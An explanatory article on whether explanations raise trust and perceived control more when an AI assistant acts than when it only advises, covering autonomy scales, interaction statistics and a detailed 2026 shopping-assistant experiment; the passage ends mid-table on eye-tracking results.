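# How an AI system's autonomy changes the value of explaining itself

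## What autonomy, transparency and an interaction between them are

AI systems differ in their autonomy, or how much they do for the people who use them. One travel assistant searches the timetables and recommends the 9:40 flight to Lisbon, and the traveller buys the ticket. Another assistant buys the ticket itself. Either one can also be transparent about its reasons, for example by explaining that the 9:40 is the cheapest direct flight that lands before the traveller's meeting. Some researchers in human–computer interaction expect such explanations to increase the traveller's trust and sense of being in charge more when the assistant buys the ticket than when it only recommends the flight. They are claiming an interaction between autonomy and transparency, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other.

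Autonomy is how far a system decides on and carries out actions without a person doing or approving each step. A travel assistant that only recommends is an advice-only system, since the traveller carries out every action. An assistant that buys is an acting system, even if the traveller can stop the purchase or cancel it afterwards.

### The steps from advice to action

Engineers graded machines this way long before AI assistants existed. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presents in a table. Four of the middle levels span the range between the two travel assistants.

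| Step | What happens with the flight | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | The assistant recommends the 9:40 | Buy it, buy another, or do nothing |
| Acts after approval | The assistant buys the 9:40 once the traveller agrees | Agree or refuse |
| Acts unless stopped | The assistant buys the 9:40 in ten minutes if it receives no objection | Object in time |
| Acts and reports | The assistant buys the 9:40, then sends a notice | Cancel, if the fare allows it |

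Each step changes something different. Between "suggests" and "acts after approval", the machine takes over the clicking, but in both cases nothing is bought until the traveller agrees. "Acts unless stopped" reverses the default, so the machine buys if the traveller doesn't respond. With "acts and reports", the traveller can no longer prevent the purchase and can only seek a refund.

Further up Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts and informs the person only if asked, and at the next level only if it decides to. The computer acts alone at both levels, so they differ only in disclosure. The scale therefore mixes autonomy with transparency, and testing whether one changes the effect of the other requires varying them separately.

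Ladders of this kind are still in use. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) has five levels, from no automation to a system that decides and executes everything. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents (AI systems that take actions in a software environment) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five roles, with stricter governance at the higher levels.

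### Two readings of "high agency"

In a phrase such as "explanations matter most in high-agency settings", "agency" can mean the machine's power to act or the person's power to refuse, stop, change or undo what the machine does. A one-dimensional scale of automation hides this difference because the person's power shrinks on it as the machine's grows. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the scale for this reason and treats automation and human control as two dimensions, so a design can be high on both.

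How much a system does on its own and how much its user can do in response can vary separately. If an assistant buys a fully refundable plane ticket without asking, the traveller can still cancel it at no cost. If the ticket is non-refundable, the assistant has acted just as independently, but the traveller can do almost nothing about it. Both can also be low, as when an assistant that can only give advice shows a single fare that expires in thirty seconds, leaving the traveller little chance to respond.

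Feng and colleagues define "agency" as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the tools an agent can call. They use "autonomy" for how far its designers let it run without the user. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A capable system therefore need not be autonomous, and a developer can set up the same model to run at different levels of autonomy. This lets experimenters vary autonomy while holding the model constant.

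Suppose an experiment compares a system that suggests actions with one that acts and reports. The machine's power and the person's power both differ between the two conditions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### What a system can disclose

Transparency is information a system gives about what it is doing, will do or has done, and why. The word has other uses. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on robots, call it a "suitcase word" and include among its meanings an exoskeleton that follows the wearer's limbs without noticeable resistance. In the informational sense, four kinds of content recur, and the travel assistant can supply any of them:

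- status: "searching three airlines, two done";
- an action preview, which is a statement, made before the system acts, of what it is about to do: "I will buy the 9:40 and pay with the card ending in 12";
- reasons: "it is the cheapest direct flight that lands before noon";
- uncertainty: "the price may change before payment goes through".

Only the reasons are explanation in the strict sense. A system can preview what it will do without giving a reason, or give a reason only after the event. Alonso and de la Puente describe a model that sorts much the same content into three levels: the system's current state, goals and progress; the reasoning behind its behaviour; and projections, including the probability of failure. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* likewise lists "why" and "confidence" as separate types of explanation, alongside "what", "how" and "what if".

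Experiments often present a preview of the system's action together with the reasons for it. The shopping-assistant experiment *When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) did this, so a benefit could come from either part. An advice-only system has no action of its own to preview. At most it can describe what will follow if the user takes the advice, which makes it hard to give the same transparency to systems that advise and systems that act.

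A system called an "agent" in a study may not have acted on its own. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews experiments on agent transparency. In six of the studies (35 percent), the participants' task was to respond to the automation's proposals. For example, they chose between plans for unmanned vehicles, or accepted or rejected advice on air traffic conflicts. Results from such tasks belong near the bottom of the ladder.

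### Trust and control, felt and actual

Trust is a person's stated willingness to rely on a system, and reliance is how much the person does rely on it. A traveller may give the assistant top marks in a questionnaire and still check every booking on the airline's website, while a colleague who has no confidence in it may let it book for lack of time. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) links a different behaviour to each kind of automation. People comply or do not comply with a decision that the machine proposes, and they rely or do not rely on an action that it is taking. Trust influences both behaviours, but a rise in trust is weak evidence of a rise in either behaviour, and the reverse is also true.

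Control can similarly be perceived or actual. Perceived control is a person's sense of steering the outcome, and actual control is the power to change it. A traveller who never notices a cancel button has actual control without feeling it. If the button stays on the screen after the refund period has ended, it gives the traveller a sense of control without the power to change the outcome. The difference matters for any study of explanation because a well-written message can raise perceived control without changing the person's options.

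The behaviour experimenters most often count is the override, in which a user reverses or replaces something the system chose or did. Overriding an assistant that only gives advice means picking a different flight, which is no harder than picking the recommended one, while overriding an assistant that acts means undoing a purchase. The count is hard to interpret because few overrides may mean that the assistant chose well, that nobody checked, or that undoing was too much trouble.

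### The interaction as a calculation

To find out whether autonomy changes the effect of explanation, a researcher needs a factorial experiment, one that varies two or more factors in combination. The smallest version has four conditions: advice or action, each with and without an explanation. The quantity of interest is the interaction effect, which is a difference between differences:

interaction = (acting, explained − acting, unexplained) − (advice, explained − advice, unexplained)

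The figures below are invented. They stand for average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented data | Unexplained | Explained | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-only system | 4.8 | 5.1 | +0.3 |
| Acting system | 3.6 | 4.8 | +1.2 |
| Effect of acting | −1.2 | −0.3 | |

The entries in the last column and the last row are simple effects, meaning the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. Explanation raises trust by 0.3 points when the system advises and by 1.2 points when it acts, so the interaction is 1.2 − 0.3 = +0.9. Acting rather than advising lowers trust by 1.2 points without an explanation and by 0.3 points with one, which gives the same interaction, −0.3 − (−1.2) = +0.9. Saying that explanation helps more when the system acts is therefore equivalent to saying that acting lowers trust less when the system explains.

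Explained advice still scores higher on trust than the explained acting system, despite the interaction of +0.9. The interaction alone doesn't give the simple effects, which are how much explanation changes trust in each kind of system. It would still be +0.9 if explanation raised trust in the acting system by 0.5 and lowered trust in advice by 0.4, which would matter to a designer of advice-only systems.

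To conclude that explanation works only for acting systems, researchers need to test the difference between the two simple effects. They often test each effect separately instead. Suppose the +1.2 is statistically significant and the +0.3 is not. Those two results don't show that the effects differ from each other. Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction effect*, reviewed 645 papers and found that 93.2 percent of the 221 studies with a significant interaction interpreted it through pairwise comparisons of this general sort. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that a test of the difference needs surprisingly large samples when an effect is merely weaker in one condition.

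### A change of size and a change of sign

In the invented table, explanation always helps and acting always hurts; only the size of each effect varies. An interaction of this kind may come from the rating scale alone.

A participant who ticks 5 expresses more trust than one who ticks 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) points out that the labels on a five-point item could as well read 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, because they carry only an order. Suppose people are reluctant to give high marks, so that moving from 4.8 to 5.1 takes as much additional trust as moving from 3.6 to 4.8. Ratings of 3.6, 4.8 and 5.1 would then correspond to 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of "real" trust. On that scale, an explanation raises trust in advice from 1 to 2 and trust in action from 0 to 1. Both gain exactly one unit,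 so there is no interaction, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone which scale is right.

If the acting system with an explanation scored 5.4 instead of 4.8, explanation would still raise trust in both cases, by 0.3 points for advice and 1.8 for action. But acting would lower trust by 1.2 points without an explanation and raise it by 0.3 with one. Rescaling the ratings could not remove this interaction as long as higher ratings still meant more trust. The gain for advice, from 4.8 to 5.1, lies within the gain for action, from 3.6 to 5.4, so it would always be the smaller of the two.

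Psychologists call an interaction "removable" if rescaling can eliminate it, a distinction Geoff Loftus set out in 1978. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives the practical rule for a table with four cells. A researcher plots the results twice, once with each factor on the horizontal axis. If the lines cross in at least one plot, rescaling cannot remove the interaction. Both plots are necessary because the lines may cross in only one, as they do for the altered table.

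Interactions that no rescaling can remove are rare in print. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found four. They also describe a borderline group, in which one simple effect is exactly zero. If explanation had no effect when a system advises but some effect when it acts, the interaction would in theory survive any rescaling. In practice, a non-significant result does not establish that an effect is zero, especially when ratings are already near the top or bottom of the scale and have little room to move.

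For overrides and other yes-or-no outcomes, the interaction also depends on how the effect is measured. In a simulated example from Rohrer and Arslan, a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among staff on site. The effect is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger among remote staff as a share of the original risk (76 percent against 30). Both comparisons are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision at hand. A drop in override rates would need to be examined in both ways too.

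A change of sign offers only limited protection, because the argument about stretching concerns the four cell values, and each of these is an average of many people's ticks, which can mislead. Someone whose trust goes beyond the top of the scale can still only tick 7. This ceiling lowers the average more for a group whose trust is higher but more widely spread, so that group's average can fall below that of a group that trusts the system less. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* demonstrates such reversals, along with false alarms and misses, for interactions in factorial experiments too. In 94 papers from the main conference on human–computer interaction in 2024, Syiem and Velloso counted 257 tests across several groups or factors, and 131 of those tests used methods that, like averaging, treat the steps of a rating scale as equal. They recommend cumulative link models, which estimate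 the boundaries between neighbouring answers from the data instead of assuming equal steps.

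## Why explanation might matter more when a system acts, and why it might not

In the invented table, explanation raised trust by 0.3 points when the system advised and by 1.2 points when it acted. Four arguments suggest that real data would show a similar gap, and three others suggest a smaller gap, no gap or the reverse. The arguments start from different premises, so their predictions differ once an experiment varies more than whether the system explains itself.

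### What the user no longer sees

A traveller who books her own flight sees that the fare has gone up since yesterday, that a suitcase costs extra and that the form still has her old passport number. If an assistant books the flight, she sees none of this unless the assistant reports it. She would therefore learn much more from a message about these details when the assistant does the booking than when she does it herself.

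Norman (1989) made this argument about aircraft in *The "Problem" of Automation*. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman compares the autopilot, which compensated silently, with a first officer flying by hand, who would probably mention having to correct more and more. The captain has given up the controls in both cases, so Norman blames the lack of feedback rather than the automation.

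The first officer's remark would help even though it gives no reason. In another of Norman's cases, a second officer reported that the level in one fuel tank was dropping when it should not have been. He didn't know why, but his comment prompted the captain to investigate, and the crew found a leak. The autopilot had been hiding the leak's effect on the plane's balance. These cases are stronger evidence for telling people what a system is doing than for giving them reasons.

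If the argument is right, status messages in the four conditions will improve users' awareness of what is happening far more when the system acts. Nothing about trust follows directly from it. An autopilot that corrects for a failing engine without telling its crew gives them no reason to doubt it, and a report that it was correcting harder every minute might lower their trust. To predict that messages will also raise trust more when the system acts, we have to assume that people distrust what they cannot see.

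Making information available may not be enough either. During the fuel leak, the control wheel had turned to one side in view of the whole crew, but nobody noticed until after the second officer spoke. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes people's poor performance in supervising automation partly to poor feedback and low transparency, and partly to problems with monitoring, vigilance and trust. A status message improves the feedback, but people still have to read it. According to Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information. Users might therefore know least about what the most reliable assistants are doing.

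### Delegating the task while staying answerable

Suppose the traveller watches the assistant fill in every field of the booking form. She has lost no information, but she may still want more explanation than she would from an assistant that only recommends, because her employer will ask her about the ticket if it turns out to be a bad choice.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Delegation also creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which whoever does the work may have different aims from whoever assigned it and may withhold information. Most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, according to the paper, but a badly specified objective can also lead an agent away from what its user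 wanted. Users often give vague instructions, too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that this gives the agent considerable authority over how it does the task, and that users often find it hard to notice when the agent departs from their expectations.

A human assistant has a personal reason to be careful. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a scientist who knows that what she does now can affect her own future. This makes delegating to her more dependable even before anything goes wrong. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the response involves the people and processes around it rather than consequences for the agent itself, so the person who delegated the task has to rely more on checking.

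*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) also observes that users of an acting system must judge whether it should have taken the action at all, as well as whether the output is correct. In the study, 20 students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails and write files. The students regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the output as successful. The study did not compare versions with and without previews, so it did not test whether previews would prevent this regret.

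The delegation argument predicts that explanation will help a little with advice and a lot with action, and that the gap will grow as actions become harder to undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which is not. If the assistant buys a refundable ticket, the traveller can look at the booking and cancel it, so an explanation may help her little more than it would with advice. If the ticket is non-refundable, she needs the preview, because an explanation given after the purchase is too late for her to use. Results like these would suggest that the value of an explanation depends at least as much on whether the person can respond to it as on how much the system can do by itself.

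The weakest premise is that people still feel responsible for a task after they delegate it. *When Interfaces "Act for You"* predicts that transparency matters most when responsibility shifts to the system. But it also cites research in which several people monitored the same equipment without individual accountability and made fewer cross-checks, because each left the work to the others. A traveller who relies on the assistant to share the checking may likewise be less inclined to check, even if she has more to check, and might leave the explanation unread.

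### Perceived agency and the cost of betrayal

Vanneste and Puranam start from how people see the system. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, they examine what happens to trust as an AI seems more "agentic", meaning more able to think, plan and act for itself. They expect three effects:

- The AI seems more capable, which raises trust.
- Users judge the AI itself more and its designer less, so it matters more whether the AI seems benevolent, or to have their interests at heart.
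- Users expect to feel worse if the AI lets them down. People are averse to betrayal, and an agent can betray them in a way that a tool cannot.

Making an AI seem more agentic can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on which effects dominate.

To predict an interaction between autonomy and explanation, we also have to assume that buying a ticket makes an assistant seem more agentic than recommending one does, and that hearing the assistant's reasons changes how benevolent it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of perceived benevolence adds 0.2 points of trust in an assistant that advises and 0.5 in one that acts. An explanation that raises perceived benevolence by one point then produces an interaction of +0.3. But if the explanation reveals a preference for airlines that pay commission, and perceived benevolence falls by two points, trust drops by 0.4 for advice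 and 1.0 for action, an interaction of −0.6. The argument therefore predicts that explanation affects trust more when the system acts, but the effect can be positive or negative.

Explanation may also change how much agency users think an AI has. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, users are more likely to assume that an AI has agency when they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. Explaining a purchase might make the assistant seem more like a tool, which would reduce the harm users expect from betrayal but might also make the assistant seem less capable.

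A system's perceived agency can differ from its autonomy. A chatbot that only makes recommendations, but has a name and a warm voice, can seem more agentic than a silent script that buys tickets. An experimenter therefore has to measure perceived agency rather than infer it from what the system does. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, offers limited support for the argument. Users who saw the assistant as more personlike also rated it as more benevolent, even after controlling for how intelligent they thought it was (standardized coefficient 0.335). This association doesn't show that benevolence counts for more when an assistant seems personlike.

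### Less conversation but more explanation

*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026), a position paper without new data, distinguishes routine interaction from explanation. An agent should need less routine interaction, because people use agents to avoid directing every step. But with fewer exchanges, the user has fewer chances to notice that the agent misread the goal, and an early error can compound over later steps. The need for explanation can therefore grow, but Jang and Sundar add that people who see an AI as merely carrying out their own goals are less likely to scrutinize it or to feel that they need an explanation.

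They propose three kinds of explanation:

- Action-process explanations describe what the system did, in what order, why and with which tools. If several sub-agents share the work, the explanation identifies which one took each step and in what role, such as gathering material, drafting a message for a person to send or publishing one itself. Users can then trace a result back to its source. Jang and Sundar want the planned steps shown before execution, particularly when mistakes are costly.
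- Uncertainty explanations describe what the system assumed, which sources it relied on and where its output is most likely to be wrong. Some of this emerges only during or after the task. Users also need a way to intervene, and Jang and Sundar criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for offering little beyond pausing the agent or taking over its browser.
- Coordination explanations describe how the system divided the task among its sub-agents, whether they worked independently and how it resolved disagreements. Without this, users may take agreement among several agents as confirmation when all of them depended on the same assumption.

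A travel assistant might report that it searched three airlines and paid for the 9:40 flight, that it assumed the traveller had no suitcase, and that the sub-agent checking the fare used the same website as the sub-agent that found it. Only the payment requires the assistant to act. An assistant that only gives advice can also make a wrong assumption about luggage or check a fare against its own source. Explanations of uncertainty and coordination are needed because processes are long and complicated, which often accompanies autonomy but could be varied separately in an experiment.

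Jang and Sundar want trust to match a system's reliability, not simply to increase. Their argument therefore predicts that explanations will raise trust in a reliable system that acts and lower it in an unreliable one, with smaller changes when the system only gives advice. An experiment in which the system made both good and bad choices might find no change in average trust, even if participants had become much better at telling which choices to trust.

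They also warn that too much explanation can undermine oversight. In their view, ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps than users can review, which may discourage them from checking at all. They suggest letting users choose which explanations to see and when.

### The effort of following an explanation

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) model the worry about overload mathematically. They argue that explanations prompt people to question their own judgement as well as the system's, and that people feel less in control once this effort demands more than they can hold in mind. They call this sense of control "autonomy", but the term here refers to the user, not the machine.

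The model tracks perceived control, A, which starts at 1, and the amount of information the system provides, I, which runs from 0 to 5. Perceived control fluctuates randomly, but it also has a trend that depends on the amount of information. With the published parameter values:

trend in A = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

With no explanation, perceived control grows at a rate of 10 percent per unit of time, which is about ten minutes. When the amount of information, I, is 1, perceived control grows at 4 percent per unit, and when I is 4, it shrinks at 26 percent. Above about I = 1.53, perceived control gradually declines.

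Users stop using the AI's help when A falls to a boundary set by their working memory, the number of items they can hold in mind at once. The boundary is 0.9 minus 0.1 for each item. At I = 4, the model predicts that someone who can hold four items stops at 0.5, after about 25 minutes on average, and someone who can hold six stops at 0.3, after about 43 minutes.

Margondai and Mouloua also derive a rule for when to explain. The system should provide information when the user's perceived control (A) is high and accumulated information (I) is low, and withhold it when A is low and I is high. In their worked solution, the system explains at the maximum rate when A is above 0.9 and I is below 1.5, and stops when A is below 0.8 and I is above 2.5. But their formula for the threshold between explaining and withholding, I ≈ 3.2 − 1.5A, seems to contradict the rule. If it is read as a limit on information,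 the limit is 1.7 for a user whose perceived control is 1.0 and 2.3 for a user at 0.6, who should get less under the rule.

All of these results come from simulation. Margondai and Mouloua based the parameters on earlier psychological research and calibrated the two that govern mental load to reproduce the existing finding that performance improves with some explanation and declines with too much. They ran 5,000 simulated users per condition. The averages matched their formulas within 2 percent, and the times at which the simulated users gave up matched within 7 percent. This agreement confirms the calculations but provides no evidence about people.

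A further simulation compared three policies, and explaining according to the rule gave the best decisions:

| Policy | Simulated decision quality | Users who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Explain according to the rule | 7.8 | 47% |
| Explain at the maximum rate | 6.4 | 96% |
| Never explain | 4.1 | 10% |

The result is less surprising because the model's formula for decision quality already assumes that quality rises and then falls with more information. Margondai and Mouloua say that tests with people are under way.

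The model has no variable for what the machine does, so it predicts no interaction between autonomy and explanation without a further assumption. An acting system that saves the user work may leave her more attention for explanations, making them less of a burden than they would be with advice. But an acting system may also have forty steps to explain where a recommendation has one reason, which could push the amount of information past the threshold. The interaction would be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Length and timing matter in both, so a poor result for long explanations of actions would not rule out a benefit from short ones.

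### Reasons the user disagrees with

A clear, accurate and short explanation can still lower users' trust if they learn from it that they would have chosen differently. Suppose an AI assistant explains that it chose the 9:40 flight because it was the cheapest direct one, but the traveller would gladly have paid €30 more to leave after lunch. If the assistant only recommended the flight, she can ignore the advice, and she may even appreciate knowing why it didn't suit her. If it has already bought a non-refundable ticket, she learns that it spent her money on the wrong priority.

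Because of this, the interaction might not show up in an average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reasons match the user's priorities in 70 percent of tasks.

| Invented data | Reasons match (70%) | Reasons don't match (30%) | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-only system | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.15 |
| Acting system | +1.0 | −2.0 | +0.10 |

In both kinds of task, the explanation matters far more when the system acts, but the average interaction is close to zero (−0.05) because the effect is positive in one kind and negative in the other. An experiment whose assistant always chooses sensibly would miss the negative effect and find a strong positive interaction.

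A drop in trust is not necessarily bad. If the assistant is pursuing the wrong priority, the user is better off finding out, preferably from a preview that leaves time to correct it. Designers who judge explanations by whether they raise trust would count one that lowered it as a failure.

### Advice also needs reasons

Someone who receives advice needs the reasons behind it to decide whether to follow it. A recommendation to take the 9:40, for example, is hard to evaluate without knowing whether the assistant was minimizing price, travel time or the risk of missing the meeting. The National Academies' definition of explainability covers both actions and advice, describing it as support for understanding the reasoning behind a system's "actions or recommendations". Arguments that explanation matters more when a system acts tend to assume instead that explanation adds little to advice.

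Explaining an action after the system has taken it can help the user reverse it or give better instructions next time, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. On this argument, explanations alone should raise trust and perceived control more for advice than for completed actions, which makes the interaction between explanation and autonomy negative. The difference should shrink if the system previews the action and leaves time to object, because the user can then respond to the explanation as they would to advice.

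This is compatible with Norman's argument because the two concern different information. Users of an acting system may mainly need to know what it is doing, while users of an advice-only system may mainly need to know why it recommends what it does. If an experiment presents both kinds of information together, a positive interaction could come entirely from the status and previews.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

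If explanation has a more positive effect on trust when a system acts, that result would fit all four arguments for such an interaction. The cognitive-load model could also account for it if the acting system saves its users effort. Telling these accounts apart requires changes beyond the basic four conditions.

| Change to the experiment | What the accounts predict |
|---|---|
| Provide status and reasons in separate versions | If lost information is the cause, status helps acting systems most. If advice needs reasons, reasons help advice most. |
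| Let users watch every step, but make the action irreversible | The lost-information argument predicts little extra benefit from explanation. The delegation argument predicts a large one. |
| Make an advice-only assistant seem more agentic, for example with a name and a voice | If perceived agency is the cause, explanation has a larger effect even though the assistant still takes no action. |
| Mix good choices with bad ones | If explanation helps users calibrate their trust, it raises trust in the good choices and lowers it in the bad ones, more strongly when the system acts. |
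| Lengthen the explanation | If mental load is the cause, the benefit shrinks and then reverses, sooner for people with less working memory. |
| Explain after an irreversible action instead of before it | The delegation argument predicts that most of the benefit disappears. The lost-information argument predicts that users still know more about what happened. |

Trust ratings alone will not settle these questions. To test for lost information, experimenters should ask participants what the system has just done and count how many of its errors they notice. To test the delegation argument, they should ask participants how responsible they feel, since the argument fails if people stop feeling answerable once the system takes over. For the cognitive-load model, they should have participants rate mental effort and perceived control repeatedly during the task, because a single rating at the end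 cannot show whether perceived control declined as the explanations accumulated or was low from the start.

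## The shopping-assistant experiment that found the interaction

In March 2026, Stefanos Balaskas and three colleagues published *When Interfaces "Act for You"*, an experiment led from the University of Patras in Greece that varied the autonomy and transparency of a shopping assistant. Including an action preview and reasons in the assistant's messages raised participants' trust by 0.552 points when the assistant only recommended products and by 1.513 points when it filled the shopping cart itself. The arguments for explaining actions predict this interaction. The effect is large as reported, but its size is uncertain because some of the published averages are higher than the rating scale allows.

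### The mock shop and its assistant

The researchers recruited 80 adults aged 18 to 45 to use a mock online shop in a laboratory. In each of three short tasks, participants chose a product and reviewed the cart, and in some tasks they also selected a shipping option or applied a coupon. The tasks ended at a checkout page where nobody paid anything. A chat assistant built into the shop helped throughout.

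Every participant used the assistant in two modes. In the recommending mode, it suggested a product and, where relevant, a coupon and a shipping option, and the participant did all the clicking. In the acting mode, it put the product in the cart, applied the coupon, chose the shipping and moved on to the checkout page, and the participant could undo or edit any of these steps. The starting mode varied between participants so that practice would not favour either.

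The experiment randomly assigned participants to see either minimal or full messages. Minimal messages stated the recommendation or confirmed the completed actions. Full messages added an action preview and a short reason, such as how the product met a requirement on price, rating or delivery.

After each task, participants rated their trust in the assistant, their perceived control, their unease about delegating, and how well they understood what the assistant did and why (perceived transparency). The shop's software logged overrides and the time each task took, and an eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

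The researchers excluded eight people, four for poor eye-tracking data and four for failing a manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived the experimental condition as intended. The remaining 72 people, 36 in each group, completed 216 tasks in total, 54 in each of the four conditions.

### Trust when the assistant recommends and when it acts

The baseline in the statistical model is the assistant that recommends and sends minimal messages. The coefficients for trust are −0.345 for acting, +0.552 for full messages and +0.960 for the interaction between the two. If we set the baseline to zero, the trust score for any other condition is the sum of the coefficients that apply to it. All three apply to an assistant that acts and sends full messages, so its score is −0.345 + 0.552 + 0.960 = +1.167.

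| Trust, relative to the baseline | Minimal messages | Full messages | Effect of full messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends | 0 | +0.552 | +0.552 |
| Assistant acts | −0.345 | +1.167 | +1.512 |
| Effect of acting | −0.345 | +0.615 | |

(The researchers' own figure for the effect of full messages in the acting mode is 1.513; the difference is rounding.)

When the assistant acted instead of recommending, participants trusted it less if its messages were minimal and more if they were full. The raw averages follow the same pattern, falling from 3.97 to 3.61 with minimal messages and rising from 4.52 to 5.12 with full ones. Because the effect of acting changed direction, rescaling the ratings could not remove this interaction.

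Balaskas and colleagues describe the reversal cautiously and do not report a test of the +0.615. Their confidence intervals imply a margin of about ±0.16, which leaves it well above zero. The true margin may be wider, because the model allows participants to differ in their overall trust but not in how strongly they react to an assistant that acts. Even so, the interaction's 95 percent interval, 0.738 to 1.183, would still exclude zero if it were twice as wide.

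The −0.345 coefficient for trust applies only to minimal messages, though the abstract lists lower trust among the effects of acting. Averaged over both groups, acting raised trust by 0.135 points. On these figures, acting would not lower trust for a shop that already planned to use full messages.

### More perceived control, with the same options

For perceived control, the coefficients are −0.614 for acting, +0.085 for full messages and +0.719 for the interaction.

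| Perceived control, relative to the baseline | Minimal messages | Full messages | Effect of full messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends | 0 | +0.085 | +0.085 |
| Assistant acts | −0.614 | +0.190 | +0.804 |
| Effect of acting | −0.614 | +0.105 | |

Full messages raised trust in both modes, but they raised perceived control only when the assistant acted. In the recommending mode, the change in perceived control was +0.085, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.454). This is plausibly because people who do all the clicking already feel in charge. A good reason can make a recommendation more convincing, but the user hasn't given up any control for it to restore.

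There may also have been little room for perceived control to improve when the assistant only made recommendations. Participants who received recommendations with minimal messages already rated it 4.59 out of 5 on average. Ratings could have gone somewhat higher, since they averaged 4.83 for the acting assistant with full messages, but a small benefit from adding full messages to recommendations would have been hard to detect.

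The +0.085 is the simple effect for the recommending mode, but Balaskas and colleagues call it an overall main effect and conclude that transparency had no reliable main effect on control. Averaged over both modes, full messages raised perceived control by about 0.445 points.

With full messages, acting changed perceived control by +0.105, with a margin of about ±0.20. The messages therefore removed the loss of perceived control. They turned the loss of trust into a gain, but there is no good evidence that they did the same for perceived control.

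Both groups had the same undo and edit options, so full messages raised perceived control by 0.8 points without giving participants any more power over the result. The questionnaire may have contributed to the gain, because one of its three statements about control was about whether the outcome reflected the participant's intentions. A message explaining how the product met the requirements could increase agreement with that statement even if the participant felt no more able to steer the assistant. The researchers don't report the statements separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this one.

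### Unease, overrides and time

The interaction did not extend to participants' unease, their corrections or the time they took.

| | Recommends, minimal | Recommends, full | Acts, minimal | Acts, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unease | 3.72 | 3.24 | 4.44 | 3.88 |
| Tasks with an override | 18 of 54 | 17 of 54 | 31 of 54 | 30 of 54 |
| Average time per task | 177 s | 180 s | 150 s | 150 s |

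In the model, having the assistant act instead of recommend raised unease by 0.753 points when messages were minimal. Full messages lowered unease by 0.476 points when the assistant recommended. The interaction was −0.090, with an interval from −0.381 to +0.200, which rules out an interaction as large as the one for trust, though full messages may have reduced unease slightly more when the assistant acted. Participants trusted the acting assistant with full messages most, but they were more uneasy about it than about the recommending assistant with minimal messages.

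Balaskas and colleagues suggest that messages help people understand and verify what an assistant does, while unease comes from having it act for them at all. That could explain why unease stayed higher in the acting mode. But full messages reduced unease by about half a point in both modes, so information also affected it.

For overrides, the estimated interaction is almost exactly zero. In each message group, 13 more tasks had an override when the assistant acted, and in each mode, one fewer task had an override with full messages. But the sample is too small to rule out a real interaction. The estimated odds ratio of 1.010 has an interval from 0.332 to 3.073, so full messages could have cut the effect of acting on the odds of an override to a third, or tripled it.

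The increase in overrides when the assistant acts is also hard to interpret. The software counted these actions as overrides: removing or replacing the suggested product, undoing an addition to the cart, changing the shipping, and removing or changing a coupon. A participant who disliked a recommended coupon could ignore it without registering an override, but if the assistant had already applied the coupon, the participant had to remove it, which counted as one. The researchers describe an optional measure of whether the final order matched the recommendation, which would be a fairer comparison, but they report no results for it.

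When the assistant acted, participants saved about 26 seconds per task with minimal messages and 29 with full ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.282). Full messages increased trust and perceived control without noticeably slowing participants down.

### Where participants looked

The eye tracker provides some evidence about how participants supervised the assistant.

| | Recommends, minimal | Recommends, full | Acts, minimal | Acts, full |
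|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the chat | 27.8% | 33.3% | 28.2% | 38.2% |
| Switches between chat and controls, per task | 7.1 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| Time until first look at the updated cart or controls | not applicable | not applicable | 850 ms | 523 ms |

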